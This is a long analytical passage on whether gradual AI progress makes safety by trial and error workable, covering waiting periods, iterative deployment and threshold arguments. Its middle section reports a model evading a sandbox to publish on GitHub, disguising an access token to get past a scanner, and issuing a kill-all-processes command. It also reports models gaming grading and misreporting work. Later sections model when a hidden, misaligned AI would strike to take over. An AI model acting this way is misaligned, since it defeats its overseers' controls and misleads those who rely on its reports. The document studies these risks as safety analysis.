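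The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Two groups of forecasters used it to estimate the effect of a waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumed a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, for every improvement to an AI model. In the simulation, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from wide ranges.

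Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the last model to complete its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A drawback of gradual progress is therefore that holding back the newest model doesn't slow a developer down very much.

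The six-week training delay had even less effect. Lifland estimates that it postponed dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research at Anthropic continued during the delay, so a delay that hurts a company in a close race may hardly affect when dangerous capabilities emerge.

These estimates fall far short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days long, but by only 2.1 days when it is 60 days long. If that ratio keeps falling, a company would have to wait more than about six months to delay superintelligence by a year. Researchers at the AI Futures Project have also suggested a much stricter limit, under which only AI systems at least nine months old could help with AI research.

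Four months would still give the developer in the illustrative example about one more round, but the regulator needs six times as long. If the regulator were only two weeks short of a full round, as in the case where doubling times shorten, even the smaller delay would be enough. The wait also guarantees some testing before a new model joins the research that produces its successor, a benefit that the estimates of delay do not measure.

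Critics who want AI development to stop find the proposal far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing to 85. If a point of no return were six model generations away, and nothing else progressed during the waits, the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls those assumptions optimistic, and Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days suggests he is right.

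Häggström also thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic has not committed to a delay of 60 or 90 days without a law that also binds its competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions the belief behind the whole plan, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that Anthropic's standards will be anywhere near adequate for superintelligence.

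Lifland likes waiting periods but disagrees with Amodei about how much time people need. He expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably have to be international. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Their disagreement is about N, the number of rounds needed to solve alignment. An extra year can be enough for someone who thinks a few more rounds will solve it, but not for someone who thinks it needs dozens.

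Another plan would stop development only when a company failed to show that its next model was safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver expects. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to approve. A fixed wait avoids some of that difficulty, because it is much easier for an auditor to count days than to judge safety.

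Opponents of regulation object to its cost. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to shut out smaller ones. He argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses with many small custom models cannot. This objection has more force against the testing and auditing requirements than against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities.

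Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asks why the AI industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. That is a good reason to let someone outside the industry set the length of a waiting period and check that companies comply. It doesn't show that a waiting period would fail, because a company can have a selfish reason to propose a good rule.

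### Legislation on both sides of the Atlantic

The slow institutions that Amodei complains about would have to enact any compulsory waiting period. His first essay on pacing appeared on 12 September 2026, and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House seventeen days later. But in early December, VandeHei and Allen reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. If Congress takes several years to mandate a 60-day wait, the law will come too late for most of the takeoffs that its supporters fear.

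The European Union already had an AI law but postponed some of its requirements. An amendment to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, the day before employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The amendment delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include AI that helps to decide whom to hire and AI built into some regulated products. Companies would otherwise have had to comply with the first of these duties from 2 August 2026.

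At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow more than twentyfold between the amendment and the first new date (about four and a half doublings), and about a hundredfold by the second (nearly seven doublings). Systems on the market when the duties apply may therefore be very different from those that lawmakers had in mind. The European Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years later. In the illustrative example, a regulator that slow would complete no rounds within 35 months.

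The postponement is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it looks from those figures, because the high-risk duties mostly concern particular uses of AI and the Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A delay can also be sensible if companies don't yet know how to comply, for the reason Amodei gave against regulating too early. But regulators learn a great deal from enforcing a rule and seeing where it fails, and they can't start enforcing the high-risk duties until December 2027.

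## How gradual progress could make trial and error work

A developer can finish a round of trial and error much faster than a regulator can, so optimists put most of their hope in what developers learn from one model before building the next. They expect this learning to go well if the steps between models are small.

### What a jump would spoil

In *takes on takeoff*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao lists reasons to care about a jump. He worries most that alignment methods that worked before a jump might stop working after it. Earlier research might not transfer either, and success with earlier systems might give people a false sense of security. There might be little or no time between a warning shot (a harmful but survivable failure that reveals a larger danger) and the catastrophe itself. Companies would find it harder to coordinate a slowdown, and nobody would know how close the danger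 was. Any scheme in which AI systems supervise slightly smarter ones would fail if the next system were far smarter.

If each model is only slightly better than the last, a safety method that fails will probably fail gradually. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of one model's serious violations, 97% of the next model's and 92% of the one after that. The developer has good reason to replace the monitor before the fourth model arrives. If capabilities had instead jumped after the first model, the developer might have only the 99% figure to go on.

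In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks developers can learn a lot by studying which methods keep working as models grow. He also thinks they can control a system without fully understanding it. People can use and repair Microsoft Windows, even though it has tens of millions of lines of code built up over decades and people still find security holes in it. He thinks AI developers have more control over their models than parents have over a child they raise for eighteen years.

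Small gains in ability may not be enough, though, if a model's way of thinking changes. Gao suggests that a network might start to think in a new way once it reaches some size, even if nobody has invented a new technique, and methods that suited the old way could then fail. Alternatively, a model might do more of the same kind of thinking, pass some threshold and behave differently. Some methods would fail in that case too, but developers could still rely on whatever had stayed the same inside the model.

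### Using each model to align the next

MacAskill's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length, gives weaker AI a much larger role. MacAskill thinks sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. He accepts that AI could go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years, but that is slower than the days or seconds Yudkowsky once considered.

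MacAskill complains that the book skips the period between current models and a strong superintelligence. He considers that period crucial, because people would then have a vast amount of AI labour to use on alignment and a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems would be like. He writes "AGI-" for AI just short of AGI and "AGI+" for AI just beyond it. People first have to align or control AGI-. They then have to do the same for AGI with the help of AGI-, and for AGI+ with the help of both, so nobody has to align a superintelligence with human effort alone.

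*I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the initials of the book's title) finds a similar gap in the argument. People who build superintelligence will already have much more powerful AI than today's, and may be far more experienced at getting it to do things. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that these differences don't change the outcome, but their book gives almost no reasons.

Barak reports the objection that an AI used for alignment research would be either too weak to do more than help a little with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or too clever to trust. Continuous progress makes this objection less convincing, because there should be many systems between those extremes. But it doesn't guarantee that any of them is both useful enough and safe enough.

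### Survivable warnings and time to adapt

Barak expects failures to grow over time, as in the story of the successive Bobs. For example, an attacker's hidden instructions might trick a model into leaking private data long before any failure could kill everyone. He thinks any tendency to act covertly would also change gradually from one model to the next, so people would see it in real use even if they had missed it in the laboratory. Gradual change would not help if, as his critics fear, an AI behaved well until it could defeat humans.

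Society can also use the time between steps to strengthen its defences. Barak gives the example of hacking. If the length of task that AI can complete grows about fourfold a year, there should be a noticeable gap between AI as good as a top human expert, a top hacking team, and the best national agencies. Defenders would be using AI during those gaps too. The gaps are shorter than when he wrote, because METR's more recent growth rate is roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a sixteenfold increase takes about fourteen months instead of two years.

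One commenter on Barak's essay proposed testing this optimism on today's models. If the loop works, these models should almost never fail at safety tasks within their ability, for example by deleting a whole codebase, lying in their written reasoning or refusing a request they ought to accept. The commenter saw no sign that current methods could achieve this in easy cases and was unwilling to rely on them in hard ones.

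A participant in the discussion under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* thinks this standard is too strict, since engineers keep making cars safer without ever making them perfect. Another participant answered with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold rubber seals failed to hold in hot gas. Many small improvements elsewhere in the shuttle could not make up for that one failure. How reliable a system must be therefore depends on how much harm its remaining failures can do. People can tolerate a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files once in a thousand jobs, but the same failure rate would be far too high for an AI that could take over.

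### What else has to go right

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists what he thinks MacAskill's hope requires. Alignment must be easy enough for people to solve with the help of AI that is too weak to be dangerous. People must also have enough calendar time to solve it, so no late breakthrough or feedback loop can speed up AI progress too much. The most careful companies must avoid any important mistake, and the least careful must either act responsibly too or be stopped.

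Bensinger later added a note that he might have misunderstood MacAskill, who does want the option of slowing AI down. But optimists need most of these premises whether or not MacAskill holds them. Only the premises about time have much to do with continuity. For example, a careless company can still release a dangerous model even when each model is only slightly better than the last.

Bensinger is not confident about continuity either. He says a trend usually predicts progress for a few years, until something changes and a different trend predicts it better. Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, held for an unusually long time, but he thinks this was partly because the chip industry used it as a target. He also recalls that Christiano, who lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, had said in 2022 that losing it might raise his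 estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff to 50%.

Bensinger thinks even smooth progress would help very little. He compares it to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. The comparison fits if developers are only hiding symptoms, as he believes. But AI developers do sometimes find out why a model misbehaves and change its training, whereas alchemists never got any closer to making gold. The main disagreement is over whether those corrections would still hold in a superintelligence. With more rounds of practice, developers should at least see which ones are already failing.

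### OpenAI's two worlds

In early 2025 OpenAI made continuity the basis of its safety policy. The company wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to imagine AGI arriving at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

In what OpenAI calls a "discontinuous world", people can only practise for the moment when AGI arrives, so they should treat current systems with far more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI says this reasoning led it to withhold GPT-2, its 2019 language model, at first. In a "continuous world", developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. Deployment then "aids rather than opposes safety", because it shows how people use and misuse a model and gives society time to adjust. OpenAI calls this policy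 iterative deployment.

OpenAI would therefore change its conclusion if it changed its mind about continuity. It observes that views on the release of ChatGPT depended on the same premise, since people who expected a jump thought the release was bad for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also accepts that a future model might be too risky to release normally, and says it might then test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users or release only things the model had made. It believes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but admits that this is unproven.

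Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the release of GPT-2 and objected to the company's account of its history. According to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage said that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He considered this entirely consistent with iterative deployment, and said that none of the caution over GPT-2 had assumed that AGI would arrive in a jump.

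Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was implying that people needed overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on a concern, and that the company should otherwise "just keep shipping". His example shows that a company can expect continuous progress and still hold a model back while learning from it. Continuity is a reason to learn from each system, but it doesn't determine how many people should have access in the meantime.

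Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its writer's views rather than the institute's, focuses on the speed of progress, which the word "continuous" doesn't specify. Being able to predict a dangerous situation doesn't make it safe. OpenAI itself expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the world afterwards would probably differ more from today's world than today's world differs from the world of the 1500s.

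The response takes this to mean that OpenAI expects centuries of change within a few years. That goes slightly beyond what OpenAI wrote, because OpenAI predicted when the transformation would start but not how long it would last. But the omission supports the main complaint, because a company that relies on learning from each system before the next one arrives needs to say how much time it expects to have between them.

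The response also objects to the plan of having AI solve alignment. Nobody knows at what level of ability AI could solve alignment, at what level it could cause a global catastrophe, or which level comes first. If AI becomes able to solve alignment first, small steps help because developers could stop before it becomes able to cause a catastrophe, whereas a jump might carry them past both levels at once. If AI becomes that dangerous first, even the smallest steps would take developers into danger before AI could help them with alignment.

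### Catching misalignment instead of preventing it

Anthropic's version of the case, the 2025 proposal *Putting up Bumpers*, assumes that developers will still not understand alignment well when the first AGI systems arrive. It is named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, so that even a badly aimed ball hits some pins. Developers would similarly put less effort into aligning a model perfectly at the first attempt and more into catching and correcting misalignment.

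Developers would train a model to be helpful and honest, and audit it at several points using many methods. Some would examine the model's internals, and others would test its behavior on unusual prompts. If an audit found a warning sign, the developers would look for the cause, such as a badly designed reward, then return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped. Then they would release the model gradually and keep monitoring it, and if they saw a serious new warning sign, they would again look for the cause.

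Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found that the model was gaming the grading of its coding tasks, and it partly corrected the fault by adjusting the training.

The plan depends on two predictions: that the process will produce a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that this model will really be aligned. Anthropic acknowledges that repetition weakens the second prediction. If developers keep retraining until a model passes the same tests, they may end up with one that is good at passing them without being aligned.

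An invented example shows why the number and quality of the tests matter so much. Suppose that an aligned model always passes, that each check misses a misaligned model one time in three, and that the checks fail independently. If a share m of training attempts produces a misaligned model, and such a model gets past every check with probability q, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is:

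mq ÷ (mq + 1 − m)

| Training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Number of checks | Average attempts until a model passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 2 | 8.3 | 92% |
| 99% | 6 | 88 | 12% |

Six checks are far better than two, but they can't fully compensate for a training method that nearly always fails. A developer who needed 88 attempts should suspect that the method was bad and distrust the model that finally passed. The example is also too optimistic, because it treats each attempt as a fresh start. Real developers would change the training in response to the checks, which could make each check easier to get past.

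Anthropic thinks developers with excellent versions of all its proposed checks might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the checks much. With only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions could be too many. Anthropic would test the checks by asking researchers who know all of them to build a deliberately misaligned model that can get past them. If the researchers succeeded, the checks would need improvement, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety because the researchers could try only a few of the possible misaligned models.

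The proposal covers AI at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expects the proposal's assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people, because existing methods may no longer align these systems, and the systems may get around checks in ways no human tester would think of. It hopes that by then trustworthy human-level AI will be doing much of the safety research. The plan therefore works only if progress through the human level is slow enough for developers to use human-level AI for this research, and if competitors and regulators give developers time for as many attempts as alignment takes.

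### A failure that OpenAI found in use

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that there were essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release would clearly have missed. A case at OpenAI the following year tested whether this was still true. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes what happened when the company let its own staff use the model in a limited, monitored way.

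Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. The new model often kept looking for a way out. In one internal test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit their work on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its work to GitHub.

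In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get them from the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

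OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught such behaviour, and its controls mostly checked one action at a time. Over a long task, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, since losing track of them had been part of the problem. It added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the model and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done and more control over it.

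OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of its misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of these cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

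This is a success for trial and error. The failures were new, people noticed them, and OpenAI learned enough from them to improve the model and its safeguards. OpenAI also found that models which did better on the new tests behaved more safely in use, which is some evidence that they had not just learned to pass the tests. However, OpenAI gives no figures for this finding or for the replay, and several weeks is a short trial for a model whose tasks may last for weeks. The command that timed out did no damage, but the safeguards had not stopped it.

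The loop also started late, because OpenAI discovered the problem only after it had deployed the model inside the company. Restricting access to employees doesn't limit what a model can do once it gets out of its sandbox. If this model had been able to do irreversible harm, internal use would have been the first critical try. Tests with much longer tasks might have caught the problem earlier, so the case doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about thorough testing, but it does show how easily a leading company can fail to test thoroughly.

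The failures were mild, which gave OpenAI the chance to correct them, but even a mild failure could not be fully undone. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, also used and credited the idea. The spread of a better training technique harmed nobody, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to take back a dangerous one.

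The repairs also did not end OpenAI's problems with containment. Its models attacked Hugging Face in the same month that the company published its account. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

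## How smooth growth can have sudden effects

A steady rise in AI ability can have an abrupt effect, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They accept that METR's trend looks smooth, but they don't find it reassuring. Optimists, by contrast, expect most AI failures to start small, as OpenAI's did, if each model is only slightly better than the last.

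### Neutrons and brains

Their main example is nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if this factor is below one and grows if it is above one. Adding a little uranium moves the factor smoothly from just below one to just above it, without changing the individual collisions.

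Suppose a reaction starts with a million neutrons and runs for ten thousand generations. If the number of neutrons is multiplied by 0.999 each generation, about 45 are left at the end, but if the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 billion. In a 2021 debate about takeoff, Yudkowsky used these two factors to answer Christiano's point that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed that the mediocre AI would come first, but thought it might come only a month earlier, or even an hour.

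The example shows that a very small difference can decide whether growth happens at all, but not that the growth will be fast. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 690 generations to double. That is quick in a bomb, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but a new AI model takes weeks or months to train. AI research that had only just become self-sustaining would therefore speed up slowly at first. But unlike neutrons, which don't add uranium, smarter AI might raise its own multiplication factor, so progress could accelerate later.

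Yudkowsky and Soares also return to the gap between chimpanzees and people. They add that human brains are three or four times larger, and that our ancestors' brains grew gradually. Nobody knows which change mattered most. It may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to become good enough. An AI might similarly lack only one thing, such as long-term memory, and improve abruptly once developers supplied it.

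A three- or fourfold increase in size, like the one from chimpanzee to human brains, is small for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. But this growth also weakens the comparison between brains and AI, because it equals five or six such increases in a row and still didn't produce a change in ability as large as the difference between chimpanzees and people.

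Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction without relying on thresholds. They write that takeoff speed "doesn't affect the outcome", because AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They still think thresholds matter, because people may have little time left once the danger is obvious. If bacteria in a dish double every hour, the colony takes a day or two to become visible and then covers the dish within hours.

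Their claim about speed is true only if people would learn too little from a slower takeoff to change its outcome. Christiano and Collier dispute that, and an example about neutrons can't settle the disagreement.

### Ratings and results in chess

In 2026 a blogger applied the argument to dangerous abilities in general. The blogger argues that even if an AI gained only one IQ point a day, people would see it go fairly suddenly from sometimes outwitting them to reliably doing so. The clearest example is chess. According to the blogger, computers improved by 50 rating points a year for forty years, but a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% in 2010.

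Chess players' Elo ratings predict their results. If a player's rating is d points above an opponent's, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of about 380 points gives an expected score of 90%, and a deficit of the same size gives 10%. Going from one to the other takes about 760 points, or just over fifteen years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the grandmaster would still score about 34%. A reversal in ten years would need about 76 points a year, so the blogger's claim doesn't follow from the blogger's own figures.

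The rate of 50 points a year is about right. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) gives the same figure. The best chess program was rated 1631 in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and 3558 in July 2020, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), an average gain of about 54 points a year.

The blogger's starting point is more doubtful. AI Impacts found that the best program overtook the highest human rating in 2006, with 2902 points against Garry Kasparov's 2851. On a straight line from 1984 to 2006, the best program of 2000 would be rated about 2555. Kasparov might have scored 85% against it, but a grandmaster rated 2500 would have scored slightly less than half. These comparisons are rough because the programs earned their ratings mainly by playing one another.

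The formula also shows how sudden a reversal is, since its length is the width of the transition divided by the speed of progress. Programs that gained 500 points a year would have completed the reversal in about eighteen months. Because d is a lead, it also depends on the opponent's progress. If grandmasters had improved by 40 points a year while programs improved by 50, the reversal would have taken 76 years. A takeover likewise depends on the world as well as the AI, as Collier points out, so better defences can stretch out the transition.

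Transitions in other fields have varied widely in length. AI Impacts found that computers took over thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman at Go, but only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images.

### Tasks with many steps

Success can also rise suddenly when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Suppose an AI has the same chance of getting each step right, its mistakes are independent, and it can't correct them. Its chance of completing a hundred steps is its chance of getting one step right, raised to the hundredth power. Raising the chance per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises the chance of completing the task from 37% to 90%.

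| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement in reliability of less than one percentage point looks tiny on a graph, but it can cut errors tenfold. Lewis calls such progress a "long march through the nines" and gives the example of an autopilot, which may be useless until it eliminates almost all of its rare errors.

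The table also shows that researchers can see the change coming by testing the AI on shorter tasks. When it completes 90% of the ten-step tasks, it still fails at nearly all the thousand-step ones. *Why science fiction scenarios of AI's emergent behavior* makes a similar point about a sum with a ten-digit answer. The share of completely correct answers seems to jump, but the number of correct digits rises gradually.

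The blogger thinks a takeover would require several abilities at once, such as escaping from a developer's computers, persuading people, designing viruses and doing AI research. Needing them all makes the chance of success rise more steeply as the abilities improve. A plan that needs four independent abilities succeeds about 6% of the time if each works half the time, and about 81% of the time if each works 95% of the time.

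The abilities might arrive at different times, and developers could then study the early ones before the last appeared. The blogger replies that they will probably arrive close together, because all of them depend on general intelligence. The blogger adds that if one did lag, the others would be much stronger by the time it caught up, and that developers may not be tracking every dangerous ability. The reply is fair, but while one ability was missing, developers would also have something specific to test for and perhaps withhold.

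### The case of coding agents

The blogger's main evidence from AI itself concerns coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful for programming. By November, in the blogger's view, Claude Opus 4.5 was revolutionising it. The new model was an incremental improvement on its predecessors, but it was skilled and reliable enough for people to hand over much larger jobs.

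Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, sees a similar pattern beyond programming. He thinks growth in AI's power to affect the world has sped up dramatically, even though progress on some benchmarks has not. Yudkowsky gave the earlier example of AlphaFold, a protein-folding program. Its second version, unlike its first, was good enough to start replacing other methods of working out a protein's shape.

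But programmers had plenty of warning. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, came out in June 2021, more than four years before Opus 4.5. Early agents visibly failed, making one error after another and not speeding up experienced developers. Much of the change was also predictable, since a time horizon that grows tenfold a year grows more than fivefold in nine months. Coding agents are good evidence that usefulness can rise very quickly, but unless an AI had a reason to hide a dangerous ability, they are weak evidence that it would arrive without warning.

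### Would failed attempts come first?

Even on a steep S-shaped curve, there is a period when success is possible but unreliable. A chess program loses many games to grandmasters while its expected score against them rises from 10% to 90%. If AI systems tried to take over whenever they had any chance, most early attempts would fail, and people would probably learn of the danger from those failures.

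A patient AI would hide this middle stage. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait until it could hide everything, and then strike. He expected developers to mistake the waiting AI for a well-behaved one, because it would avoid doing anything they would catch.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that an event on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001 can happen without one a tenth the size coming first. Terrorists had in fact carried out a smaller attack on the World Trade Center in 1993, a bombing that killed six people. But he also said that the world reacts very differently to small attacks and large ones, and the reactions to the 1993 and 2001 attacks support this.

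Waiting has risks for the AI too. *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that further training might change its goals, or that its developers might replace it. The AI would have to weigh those risks against its improving chances. As a simple model, suppose its chance of winning follows the chess formula, its lead over humanity grows steadily, and it cares only about eventually winning. It should then strike when its chance of winning reaches:

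1 − h ÷ a

Here a is the continuous growth rate of the AI's odds of winning, and h is the continuous rate at which it risks losing its goals or its opportunity. The table gives the chance of winning at which it would strike.

| Growth in the AI's lead | 10% yearly risk from waiting | 20% yearly risk | 50% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points a year | 63% | 22% | Strikes at once |
| 200 points a year | 91% | 81% | 40% |
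| 500 points a year | 96% | 92% | 76% |

An AI that calculates correctly may still make an attempt that is quite likely to fail when progress is slow. If progress is fast, it gains so much by waiting that it holds back until it is almost sure to win. Fast progress can therefore prevent attempts with middling odds of success, even if ability grows without a jump.

The model may overstate an AI's willingness to wait. Once trained, an AI doesn't become smarter by waiting. Its position improves only if people give it more power, or if later AIs share its goals and help it. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* doubts that they would share its goals, since small changes to an AI's structure or training could give its successor different ones. A weak AI might then make its attempt at once, before developers discarded it or a stronger rival acted. But an AI with poor odds could also bargain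 with people or pursue its goals lawfully, as a commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests.

Some AI systems might also misjudge their chances. Bayesian Investor's *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* (2023) argues that very capable people are often bad at judging what they can do, and that competition could push an AI to act before it had learned its limits. Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagree. One expects any system with more than about a 5% chance of taking over to be quite rational, while another thinks it might still reason badly about its own future goals because nothing in its training had made it good at that.

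The number of systems also matters. Suppose each one strikes when it believes its chance of winning is 90%, but typically misjudges its lead by 200 points in either direction. Among ten systems of equal ability, the most overconfident would strike when its real chance was about 60%. Among a hundred, that chance would be about 33%, and among a thousand, about 18%. In a world with many independent schemers, the first attempt would therefore probably fail.

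That result depends on the systems making different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably misjudge their chances in the same way. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger argues that advanced AI systems will probably be similar enough for deceptive ones to coordinate and turn on people without warning. A critic replied that this assumes a jump in what AI systems can do as a group, and that the usual arguments against jumps apply to groups too.

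The critic is right that ability grows smoothly, but a group's behaviour can still change suddenly. If AI systems learn to deceive people and to judge their own chances before they are able to win, their first serious attempt will probably succeed.

Assuming continuous progress and no solution to the problem in time, the same critic estimated a 90% chance of seeing AI do something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement. He put the chance of an AI causing major damage at 60%, and the chance of an AI trying and failing to take over the world at only 20%. So although he expected plenty of warnings, he thought the clearest one, a failed takeover, probably wouldn't happen.

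Lesser failures have appeared. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembles the critic's first category. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that often cheat on very difficult tasks and present careless work as complete. These models don't delay misbehavior until the right moment. But a model that cheats when little is at stake might still put off a takeover attempt until it was likely to succeed, so its cheating is only weak evidence that failed takeovers would come before a successful one.

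A failed attempt might also do great harm. Bayesian Investor lists possible results ranging from a fire alarm to a century of lost progress and a lifeless Earth. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* describes a plan that goes wrong and kills "only" 100,000 people. People could learn where the danger begins from a disaster of that size, but only after a terrible loss of life.

### Predicting where the threshold is

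Crossing a threshold is much less surprising if people know where it is. A forecaster in 1984 who started from the best chess program's rating and added 50 points a year would have expected the best program to pass 2851, Kasparov's rating in 2006, in about 2008. It did so in 2006. When Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942, they measured its neutrons as they added each layer and predicted which layer would bring the multiplication factor to one.

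The argument from thresholds therefore needs an extra premise, that nobody knows where the threshold is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that without knowing what carried our ancestors past the threshold, people can't tell how close AI is to a similar one. This is plausible, but it depends on the state of the science, and better measurement could make it less true even if AI kept improving at the same speed.

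METR's trend is roughly equivalent to the 50 points a year, but forecasters have no equivalent of Kasparov's rating, because nobody can safely pit AI against humanity to find out how capable it must be to win. Tests of hacking, persuasion and AI research can narrow the range of possible thresholds, but this helps less if AI improves quickly. If AI went from a 10% chance of winning to a 90% chance in eighteen months, a forecast that placed the threshold two years too late would give no warning.

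## When errors stay hidden

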